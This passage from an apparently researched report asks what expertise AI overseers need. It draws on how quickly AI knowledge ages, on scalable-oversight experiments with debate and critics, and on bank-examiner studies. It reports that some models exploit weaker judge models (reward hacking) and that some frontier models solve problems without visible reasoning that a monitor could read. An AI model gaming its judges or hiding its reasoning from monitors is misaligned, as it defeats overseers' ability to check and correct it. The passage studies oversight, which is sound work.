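The paper's adjustment does not settle whether growth in the field explains the fall in citation age, because it divides citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers. That number rises as a field grows, so dividing by it lowers the adjusted age. If growth itself makes citations younger, a correction should raise the age. The paper's figures for computer science as a whole fit the growth explanation quite well. Between 2010 and 2020, citation age tended to fall as the number of papers rose, with a correlation of −0.54.

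By Nguyen and Eger's counts, machine-learning papers on the preprint server grew from 696 in 2013 to 13,754 in 2022, doubling about every two years. In a field growing steadily at that rate, half of all papers are less than about two years old, so authors who picked references at random would cite work with a median age of about two years. The actual median was four. Papers on statistical methodology doubled about every five years, so random choice would give a median of about five years, but the actual median was ten. In both fields, authors cited work roughly twice as old as random choice would produce.

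This calculation is crude, because papers cite work from outside their own field and the server's growth partly reflects researchers who started posting there. But it shows that growth could account for most of the difference between machine learning and statistics, so the citation figures are weak evidence that machine-learning knowledge stops being true or useful sooner. They do show how much new material arrives, which an overseer's staff have to read even if the old material is still valid.

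The age of cited work varies between areas of AI research. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, with research on metrics for evaluating AI output. In 2025, reward-model papers cited work that was 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for metrics papers. Publications less than two years old made up 62% of citations in the reward-model papers and 47% in the metrics papers. An evaluation specialist may therefore have a little less new work to read than a training specialist, although almost half of the evaluation specialist's reading would still be very recent.

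### How long a model or a test stays useful

Knowledge of a particular model ages much faster. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models across more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Trišović used a language model to separate papers that used a model in their research from those that only mentioned it. She defined a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stayed above half of its peak. Lifespans were 23% shorter for each later year of release, so a model released three years after another would last less than half as long. Models from 2019 reached peak use after about four years, and models from 2023 after about eighteen months.

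Some of this shortening could come from the method. The data end in 2025 and exclude models whose use was still rising, so they include a 2023 model only if its use peaked early. Trišović repeated the analysis with different minimum observation periods and still found a strong decline, so the direction is convincing, though the exact rate is less certain. Scientists also take months to adopt a model and publish the results.

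Paying customers switch models faster. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the median version of a frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Developers announce a version's retirement after a median of eleven months, when its share is a fortieth of its peak. An overseer that took a year to write a thorough report on one version would be describing a model that few customers still paid for.

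The same paper treats a developer's work as creating two assets: the version itself, whose abilities never change, and the capability that the developer carries into later versions. An overseer's staff would also keep something from the year, because people who have spent months finding one model's weaknesses know where to look in the next. Nobody has measured how much of this knowledge carries over, though it matters more to an overseer than how long the version sells.

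Test results also go out of date. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. An official who remembered only the first result would have been wrong by a factor of sixteen after thirteen months, though reading one page would have corrected the error. The test itself is still usable because the model fails on most of the projects.

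SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that developers long used to compare models. OpenAI judged in February 2026 that it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The benchmark still produced scores, so an examiner who only checked that a developer had run it and copied the result correctly would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, someone had to examine the tests and know what the models had been trained on.

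Automated graders have a similar weakness. Trišović cites research by Singh and colleagues, who found that language models trained to judge other models' answers did poorly on answers from newer models. An overseer that built such a grader would have to recheck it with each new generation of models. Methods of oversight can also lose value. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

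### How far behind an outsider is

An overseer's staff can be up to date with everything public and still be behind the developers, though there is little sign of this gap in the published literature. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. For 2018 to 2022, the work cited in industry-funded papers was 4.79 years old on average, about three months newer than the 5.03-year average for papers without declared funding. But companies may never present their most valuable methods at conferences, and Gnewuch and Ruas found signs that industry was moving away from conferences towards its own technical reports.

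Models provide a better measure of the gap. Anyone can download an open-weight model, study its internals and train it further. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which outsiders can usually only query. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a six-month lag would equal about seven points. For comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous best score by five points when it set a record in November 2026.

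The lag matters more for some tasks than others. An overseer can test the behaviour of a closed model on the day it is released, as any customer can. But to remove the model's safeguards by further training, or to look inside it for signs that it has recognised a test, the overseer's staff need the developer's cooperation. Otherwise they must practise on an open model, and techniques that work there may fail on the closed one. The lag is also useful, because the overseer can take a dangerous ability in a closed model as a warning that an open model may have it some months later, and use that time to set thresholds and prepare safeguards.

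Developers also use unreleased models. Anthropic's lattice results came from an internal research version of Claude, and outsiders learned what it could do when the company told them. If a developer had been using a stronger model internally for three months, an overseer that relied on open models with a six-month lag would be nine months behind the developer's staff. Reading more papers or hiring better researchers would not close that gap, because people outside the company cannot practise on the internal model.

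These lags measure how far apart the models are, but not how much expertise a person loses by working with the older one. A tester might need a week with the new model to catch up, or might find that the usual methods no longer work. The loss probably depends on whether the new model is an ordinary improvement or reflects a change in how developers build models.

### What lasts and what expires

Some kinds of knowledge go out of date faster than others, and a single half-life doesn't show this. Daniel makes this point about work in general in ERE's *Let's Not Obsess About Disappearing Skills*. He distinguishes durable skills from perishable ones but rejects the "false notion that skills expire like milk".

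The durable part of an AI overseer's knowledge includes statistics, experimental design and audit method, which don't depend on how developers train their models. The arithmetic of sampling safety records is the same for every model. Testers will still need to compare a model with and without a safeguard under the same conditions, decide before a test what would count as failure, and ask whether a developer has reported every run or only the good ones. Auditors will still need to trace a claim back to the original record and get confirmation from someone with no stake in the answer.

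Training recipes, the software that lets a model act as an agent, and knowledge of how current models fail go out of date quickly. A tester may know that one model stops too early unless told to continue, or that another behaves differently when a task looks artificial, but the next version of either model may not do the same. Deming and Noray found similar turnover in job advertisements, where about a third of the changes in required skills across all occupations came from requirements for particular software.

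Experts can recover when one of their skills becomes obsolete. Deming and Noray mention a study by Horton and colleagues of what happened after Apple announced that it would no longer support Adobe Flash. Demand for Flash programmers collapsed, but their wages did not fall, because they quickly learned other tools. Presumably they could do this because they already understood programming. If testing AI models works the same way, an overseer should hire people for their durable knowledge and give them time to relearn the rest. It would still need some people whose perishable knowledge was current at the time of each test.

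Durable knowledge is also of limited use on its own. A statistician can work out how many times to run a test, but the result will be misleading if an outdated agent tool keeps the model from showing what it can do. Running the test 1,000 times instead of 100 would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error. An engineer who knows every current tool can also produce a misleading result by trying twenty versions of a test and reporting the most striking one. Either mistake could make a dangerous model look safe, and the two people are more likely to catch both if they work on the same test.

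### Current skill when AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the leading developers' code, which has somewhat changed what it means to be able to do current frontier work. A researcher who once wrote and debugged a training program may now describe the experiment to an AI agent, read what it returns and decide whether to believe it. More of the work is choosing what to try and judging the result, so frontier-current expertise is now closer to evaluative competence. This should make it easier for an overseer's staff to understand what the developers' researchers do.

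AI agents also give the overseer some of the help they give developers. An auditor who could not have programmed a safety test two years ago can now ask an agent to build one, and the cryptographers who assessed the lattice attack used AI models to optimise it. But the developer's researchers still know which experiments failed, have far more computing power, and may be using a better agent than anyone outside can buy. An overseer that relies on a developer's own model to test that developer also has to consider whether the model's mistakes would tend to favour the company.

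*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) presents an economic model of how AI changes the value of experience. In the model, better AI makes tacit knowledge that transfers between tasks more valuable and routines tied to the old way of working less valuable. People learn transferable knowledge fastest early in their careers but keep accumulating routines. Under the model's assumptions, better AI can therefore raise the return to another year of experience up to a crossover point and lower it afterwards. The paper gives no estimate for AI researchers, but its theory suggests that long experience of building models by hand could become a poor guide to whose knowledge is current.

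Judging an agent's work still takes knowledge. Suppose an agent builds a test that allows the model only 20 steps, although the task needs 50. The program runs, the log looks tidy and the model scores zero. An official who had never watched a current model work through a long task might accept the zero as evidence of safety, while a tester who had done so last month would probably ask how many steps the model had been allowed. When hiring, an overseer could give candidates an agent's finished test with a planted fault and see who finds it. The overseer would learn more from this than from asking candidates to write a training program by hand, which the developers' own staff do less and less.

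## Experiments with judges who know less than those they judge

Researchers have run many experiments in which a judge evaluates answers from a better-informed source. Most belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker AI models could supervise models that know more than they do. Typically, the judge chooses between two answers after hearing arguments from people or models that know the subject better. The researchers know which answer is right, so they can count how often the judge picks it and compare that with how the judge would have done alone.

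### Debates about a story the judge could not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters with access to the story argued for opposite answers and could quote short passages, which the software verified. The judge could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. Other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Most of the participants came from New York University's debating team.

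Judges picked the right answer after 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with an adviser, although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of their mistakes with an adviser, judges had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent could quote in a debate. Judges' mistakes in debates often came from missing a clear argument, and in a third of cases the judge had stopped too early for the debaters to challenge a false claim or a sudden change of mind.

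The opponent also has to argue well. When OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage (judges were correct 78% of the time with debate and 80% with an adviser). The model gave judges little new evidence, repeated its quotations and responded poorly to its opponent's points.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. They generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. People who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time, compared with 78% after talking to an adviser and 88% after a debate. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions. AI judges found the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as lone advisers became more persuasive.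 An overseer that reads only the developer's own safety case is closer to a judge with one adviser, though the advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time and a developer presumably does so less often.

### When the judge has the same information

In these experiments the judge lacked information, but an overseer's staff may also lack skill. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studied both problems using nine sets of questions, with AI models as judges. When the judge could not see the article that contained the answer, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article helped more than debate did. On questions in subjects such as maths, logic and science where the debaters had no extra information, debate helped judges little or not at all compared with answering alone, and the weakest judge did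 worse with it.

An overseer can fill some gaps in its knowledge by getting the right document. An official who doesn't know how often a safeguard failed needs the test records more than a debate about them. But if the official has the records and can't tell whether the test was sound, these results give less reason to think that a debate would help.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the lone adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, they rejected many more wrong answers and a few more right ones. Developers may likewise sincerely believe a mistaken safety argument, and an overseer that looks only for signs of dishonesty would probably miss the mistake.

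More recent research suggests that a critic can sometimes make up for a judge's lack of skill. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with a judge that heard only from the proposer. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

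The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken, treating the criticism as evidence rather than as claims to check. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. If the result holds for people, though, an overseer could get most of the value of a debate by commissioning one independent critique of each safety case. It would need a critic with more current skill than its own staff, and staff who can test the critic's claims.

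### When the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how much the size of the gap between judge and debater matters. They rated each model separately as a debater and as a judge, using the Elo system from chess. A judge rated J beats a debater rated D with probability 1/(1 + 10^((D − J)/400)). The judge's chance of winning is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the debater is 200 points ahead and 9% when the gap is 400 points.

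They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. On a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, generally stronger models were better judges but no more persuasive as debaters. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on a fourth, neither rating changed much with ability. These results suggest that a better judge can improve oversight even when the model being judged is very capable.

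A wider gap in ability still makes oversight less likely to succeed. Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability, enough for users to prefer its answers about ten times in eleven, and less often if it were further ahead. They calculated these figures from lines fitted to the ratings, so the figures are less certain than a direct count of debates at that gap would be.

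The researchers also expected ability to matter only within a certain range. Below some minimum, a model cannot play the game, and above some maximum, extra ability makes no difference, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. They saw both plateaus in a simple counting game. Evaluative competence would be enough in AI oversight only if there were something like the upper plateau and the overseer's staff could reach it without being able to do the developers' research. The experiments did not test whether human judges have such a plateau.

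### Judges who start with the wrong answer

The judges in the story experiments had no opinion about the stories beforehand. Officials usually have opinions about AI, and some of those opinions will be out of date. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates helped both groups. Lone advisers helped the sceptics a little but made the mainstream group less accurate. When an adviser argued against a judge's correct initial answer, only 49% of judges kept it.

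In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 507 people about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The table compares the results for human judges in the four experiments.

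| Experiment | What people judged | Without help, or beforehand | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Answers about an unread story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Answers about an unread story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 61% before the adviser, 63% before the debate | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claims about unfamiliar science and technology | 51% before the adviser, 41% before the debate | 49% | 58% |

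Debates beat advisers in all four experiments, but accuracy was much lower in the two about real science. The judges in the last row were right 58% of the time, which is clearly better than their beliefs beforehand but not far above the 50% they would have got by guessing, and too low for an overseer to rely on.

Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate verdicts from such judges. One was to rely on confident judgments. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, although only 28% of judgments met that standard. The other was to combine several people's independent votes and give more weight to the confident ones. With this method, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. An overseer might therefore ask its staff to write down their verdicts on a safety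 case before they discuss it.

Results for AI judges were less consistent. Debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Many of the models probably knew the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models argued for false claims as persuasively as for true ones when listeners had little confidence in their own answers, but were less successful in arguing for a falsehood when listeners were already confident of the truth. That gives an overseer a reason to want knowledgeable staff, but those staff would need to be right as well as confident. In these experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

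### Assistants that point out flaws

An overseer could also give its reviewers an AI assistant instead of staging a debate. In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI model. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people without its help.

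In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI later trained models to find mistakes in code written by AI. These critics caught more bugs than the human contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but the critics also reported some bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The contractors could evidently reject some of the critic's false alarms, even though they might not have found the real bugs themselves.

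The form of the help matters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence after searching the web for evidence. Workers judged 69% of these correctly without help, and 73% when they saw the fact-checker's search results and the passages it had selected. Showing them its reasoning and verdict as well gave no significant overall improvement, because workers did better when the verdict was right but worse when it was wrong.

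These benefits disappeared as the workers gained experience and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75% to 83%. By then, the selected evidence no longer helped them with the hard sentences, and the version with the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. An overseer that bought such a tool for new staff would need to test it again once they had learned the job.

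### Experts and non-experts as graders

Researchers often pay members of the public to grade AI output, and sometimes compare their grades with those of experts. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd workers and experts rated summaries for coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency with the original text. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the crowd's agreement with the experts on consistency was −0.35, while a small AI model, Gemma 3, reached 0.65. The crowd also did much worse than AI judges on coherence and relevance. On fluency, neither the crowd nor the AI judges agreed with the experts.

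The crowd workers failed to distinguish the four qualities, much as Collins's markers from outside physics gave nearly everyone the same score. But comparing a summary with its source depends more on care than on specialist knowledge, so part of the gap may come from training and effort. If so, an overseer could close that part without hiring frontier researchers.

Screening the workers does not necessarily solve the problem. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowd workers who had passed a qualification test marked errors in texts that AI models had written from data. The researchers rechecked 108 of these marks and agreed with 45%. They agreed with about half of the marks that AI models made, so the task was hard for both the workers and the models.

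Medicine is a clearer example of where a lack of knowledge matters. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), members of the public could not tell AI answers from doctors' answers, even when the AI answers were comparatively inaccurate, and identified the source correctly about 50% of the time. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), only physicians rated the accuracy and potential harm of AI medical advice, while members of the public rated whether it was clear, trustworthy and easy to act on.

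Experts also seem to work with AI differently from novices. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals as they used AI. Those with expertise in the task more often broke it into parts and reviewed the results critically, while novices more often copied the AI's output and checked only its surface.

However, expertise does not guarantee better judgement. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people to judge how well tutors had praised their students, with advice from GPT-4 models. Experienced tutors often overruled correct advice, while people who had never tutored followed it and became more accurate. On the whole, both groups were less accurate when working with the AI than the AI was alone. In *Do as AI say*, physicians made worse diagnoses from chest X-rays when they received wrong advice,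 whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research in which both experts and novices struggled to find errors in AI-written code.

### Why some help works

The successful kinds of help replace a question that the judge cannot answer with one that they can. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a program is correct but cannot follow how it works. A critic looks for an input on which the program fails and gives it to the judge, along with the correct output. The judge runs the program on that input and compares the result with the critic's answer. If they differ and the critic's answer is right, the judge knows that the program has a fault without having to understand the code. A certified quotation helps in the same way in a debate about a story, because the judge can read one passage without reading the rest.

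*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes instructions that apply this idea to AI judges by having the model act like a grader who knows little mathematics, quote a few sentences of the proof at a time, and look for unjustified claims in each passage before moving on.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the reliability of such checks with two numbers: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. Suppose a check done correctly passes a false claim 20% of the time, and the judge does 10% of checks incorrectly and accepts the claim whenever that happens. A false claim then passes one check with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, and passes three independent checks about 2% of the time. If the judge does half of the checks incorrectly, those figures rise to 60% and 22%. In practice,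 a judge who lacks the necessary knowledge would probably make the same mistake each time, so repeating the check would help even less.

A critic's help fails when judging the disputed step itself requires expertise. Suppose a developer reports that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack, and a critic replies that the testers gave it poor tools. Both sides can quote the test log accurately. To decide between them, the judge must know what a model like this one can usually do with better tools, and cannot learn that from the quotations. The critic could settle the dispute by making the attack succeed with better tools, but would need the skill and access to do so.

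### From a judge to a regulator

An overseer's staff would have some advantages over the people in these experiments. Most of the judges were members of the public or students, and they had little time (about 11 minutes per task in the COVID-19 experiment). An official can spend weeks on a safety case, consult colleagues, demand more documents and build up experience over years. The improvement among Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers suggests that experience could help a good deal, so the low scores in some experiments may underestimate what trained officials could do.

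Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every debate so that they could learn from their mistakes, but an AI overseer will rarely find out whether a verdict was right. If an overseer approves a model and nothing goes wrong, the safety case may have been sound, or the danger may not have arisen yet. Overseers could therefore gain confidence for years without becoming more accurate. They could get some feedback by practising on old cases in which later testing had exposed a mistake.

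Developers will also learn from the official's decisions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model trained on maths problems, which was rewarded for answers that a weaker judge model approved. The model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training it against a critic largely prevented this, although the researchers warn that, without limits on the model and the critic, the critic can learn to exploit the judge too. A developer that submits a safety case for every release could similarly learn which arguments an overseer accepts, even if nobody at the company intends to deceive the overseer.

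The biggest difference from an overseer's work is that the researchers chose the question. The judges knew that one of two answers was right, whereas an overseer has to decide what to ask, and the most important problem may be missing from the developer's report. Research on academic peer review is closer to an overseer's situation, because reviewers have to decide what might be wrong with a paper.

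For AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, the organisers added AI reviews to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 47% of the reviewers and committee members who answered a survey thought the AI review had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch. But 49% thought it had missed points that a person would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper under review. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), AI reviewers listed many concrete technical flaws, such as missing significance tests, while human reviewers concentrated on broader concerns.

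An overseer could use AI to check the details of a safety report, leaving its staff more time to consider what the report omits. But the AI's findings might determine what staff think about. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) notes that a detailed AI critique can influence which issues human supervisors pay attention to. Staff could reduce that risk by writing down their own concerns before reading the AI's findings.

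Judges would also need to know enough to tell when a criticism misses the point. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected comments from 45 scientists on AI reviews of papers in Nature journals. One AI reviewer noticed that a paper reported its numbers in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible value. Another apparently criticised a method for not being more accurate than an existing one. The scientist assessing that review pointed out that the method may have been meant to match the existing accuracy with less computing, and that the real weakness was the lack of clear evidence that it used less.

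## Statistical studies of bank examiners and other inspectors

Most of the judges in those experiments were amateurs who spent minutes on a question. Bank and patent examiners do their work for years, have real authority, and leave records that economists can analyse. But a regulator tends to send more and better examiners to banks in trouble, so a simple comparison could make good examiners look like a cause of bank failures. The most useful studies use cases in which something unrelated to the banks, such as a law or a political quarrel, changed who inspected them.

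### The office that moved to Dallas

Until 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Thrifts mainly made home loans. Texas had wanted the office in Dallas since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress kept it in Little Rock until they lost influence. The move to Dallas took only a few months, and the staff got little help with relocating. Of the 48 employees in the supervision division, 37 resigned. Only two of the eleven who stayed worked in the field, and together they were responsible for almost 500 thrifts.

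Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used the move to measure the effect of supervision. The thrifts had not caused the departures, and those with federal charters still had to follow the same rules as federal thrifts elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche compared the change in these thrifts' behaviour with the change at federal thrifts in other districts over the same period. If risky lending had risen by six percentage points in the district and by one elsewhere, they would have attributed five points to the loss of supervision. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is plausible because they had followed parallel trends during the year before the relocation.

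*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, a 2018 draft, reports that examinations per thrift fell by 28% in the year after the move. Visits that had normally lasted several days often took less than a day. Trainees made up 43% of the district's examiners, compared with 22% nationally. Meanwhile, the district's thrifts invested more in commercial property and construction. These riskier investments had been about 10% of their assets, and that share rose by three to five percentage points more than elsewhere on average, and by more than seven by the end of 1985. The thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster and used accounting devices to make their capital look stronger than it was.

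Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30%, causing about 24 additional failures that cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is less direct than the lending figures, because they measured how strongly risky investments predicted failure in the other districts and applied the result to this one. Counting failures in this district would have been misleading, since an insolvent thrift can stay open until a supervisor closes it and the district had hardly any supervisors.

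Two comparisons suggest that falling oil prices don't fully explain why the region's lenders got into trouble. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, increased their risky investments much more than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Commercial banks in the Dallas district that resembled the thrifts in size and business, but had different supervisors, showed no such increase.

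The district's examiners worked for a federal board in Washington and checked the thrifts' accounts for compliance. They had no authority to judge what a thrift's assets were worth or to ask for corrections. Supervisors worked for the district office, assessed loans and managers, and pressed boards of directors to make changes. The mass resignation was among the supervisors, so the district lost mainly the people whose job was to exercise judgement. This is discouraging for any overseer that hopes to rely on checking records, although the number of examinations also fell and the study cannot separate the effects of the two losses.

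In early 1986 the other eleven districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Examinations rose to more than three times their 1985 number, and the growth in risky investment stopped. The visitors knew how to supervise thrifts but had no knowledge of these ones. This is probably the best statistical evidence that people with general supervisory skill can restrain an industry. The visitors had an easier task than an AI overseer, however, because regulators already knew which investments were dangerous. Until 1980 the rules required thrifts to hold capital worth 3% of their home loans, 7% of commercial property loans and 8% of construction loans. There is no agreed scale like this for the abilities of AI models.

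Smaller differences in attention seem to matter as well. The Federal Reserve gives extra attention to the largest banks in each of its districts, so a bank may get more attention than one of the same size in a district with larger banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, compared similar banks that differed in this way. The banks with more attention held less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

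### Two examiners for the same bank

After a 1994 US law, federal and state agencies took turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) studied these alternating examinations from 1996 to 2010. Because the turns followed the calendar, federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was doing badly. Any consistent difference in their ratings of the same bank therefore had to come from the examiners or from how the bank prepared for them.

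Examiners rate a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. Federal and state examiners differed most in their ratings of a bank's management, where they have the most discretion. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital during the federal examiners' turns. The banks began to adjust some of their figures two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, and any overseer that inspects on a known schedule risks similar adjustments.

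The federal examiners seem to have noticed real problems, rather than just being harsher. Banks that they had rated much lower than state examiners had were more likely to get into serious difficulty later. The likelihood was 40% higher when the gap between the ratings was one standard deviation larger (roughly a typical difference between banks). The states with the widest gaps also had more bank failures.

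State examiners might have missed these problems because they lacked skill, or they might have seen them and let them pass. Agarwal and colleagues examined which conditions were associated with greater leniency. The table shows approximately how much the gap between state and federal ratings widened when each condition changed by one standard deviation.

| Condition | Widening of the gap | What it may reflect |
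|---|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | 50% | Incentives |
| A larger bank | 30% | Incentives or skill |
| Fewer state examiners moving on to jobs in finance | 25% | Skill |
| Weaker growth in local house prices | 20% | Incentives |
| Less of the state agency's budget spent on training | 10% | Skill |
| Fewer examiners per bank | No clear relation | Staff numbers |
| A smaller budget relative to the banks' assets | No clear relation | Money |

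Incentives appear to have mattered more than skill. State officials were most lenient when jobs were scarce, perhaps because a bank closure would have cost the local economy more jobs. But agencies that spent more on training, or had a larger share of examiners with over five years' experience, gave ratings closer to the federal ones, whereas agencies with more examiners did not. The Dallas case, which seems to conflict with this, involved losing most of a supervision division in a few months, a far larger change than the ordinary differences between states. An AI overseer that already has a workable team may gain more from training and keeping its staff than from hiring more.

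The alternating examinations show that the two groups of examiners differed but not why, because a state that trains its examiners well may differ from other states in many other ways. The measure of skill is also debatable, since it counts a later job in finance as a sign of ability, and a critic might see divided loyalty instead. In the published version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues say only that resources matter "to some extent".

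### Where examiners go next

Loyalty matters for an AI overseer because developers will want to hire any frontier researchers on its staff. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tests two explanations of why people move between regulators and banks. In the "quid pro quo" view, examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job, so fewer of them should leave for banks when enforcement is tough. In the "regulatory schooling" view, working for a regulator teaches people about rules that banks need to understand, so tough enforcement should increase both hiring by regulators and departures to industry.

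A study of about 34,000 CVs from a professional networking site compared regulators' job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. Hiring and departures both rose when enforcement was tougher, and hiring rose more. That fits both the schooling explanation and a more benign view, described in *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015), that the chance of a later job in banking helps regulators attract skilled people.

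Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that totals like these could hide favours by individual examiners. About 60% of the profiles they first collected belonged to people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, many of whom had probably never examined a bank. Schooling can also distort regulation, because staff may prefer complicated rules that make their knowledge more valuable to a future employer. An AI tester could similarly favour elaborate testing requirements that only former testers know how to meet.

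The CVs also show that good people are hard to keep. About 88% of those who started work at a regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and the best educated left soonest. An AI overseer that had to replace a third of its recruits within three years would keep losing people just as they learned how to supervise, although some turnover could be useful in such a fast-changing field because new recruits would bring newer skills.

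Supervisors recruited from industry might favour their former employers. *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks* (Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of the executives on the boards of Europe's national bank supervisors had worked in finance. Their appointments generally made no difference to banks' market value, capital or growth. But when a bank's former employee joined the board that directly supervised it, the bank's market value rose briefly. Investors may have expected favourable treatment, or just a supervisor who understood the business. The study covered board members, not examiners, but as a simple precaution, an AI overseer could keep recruits off cases involving their former employers.

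### Too little knowledge or too little time

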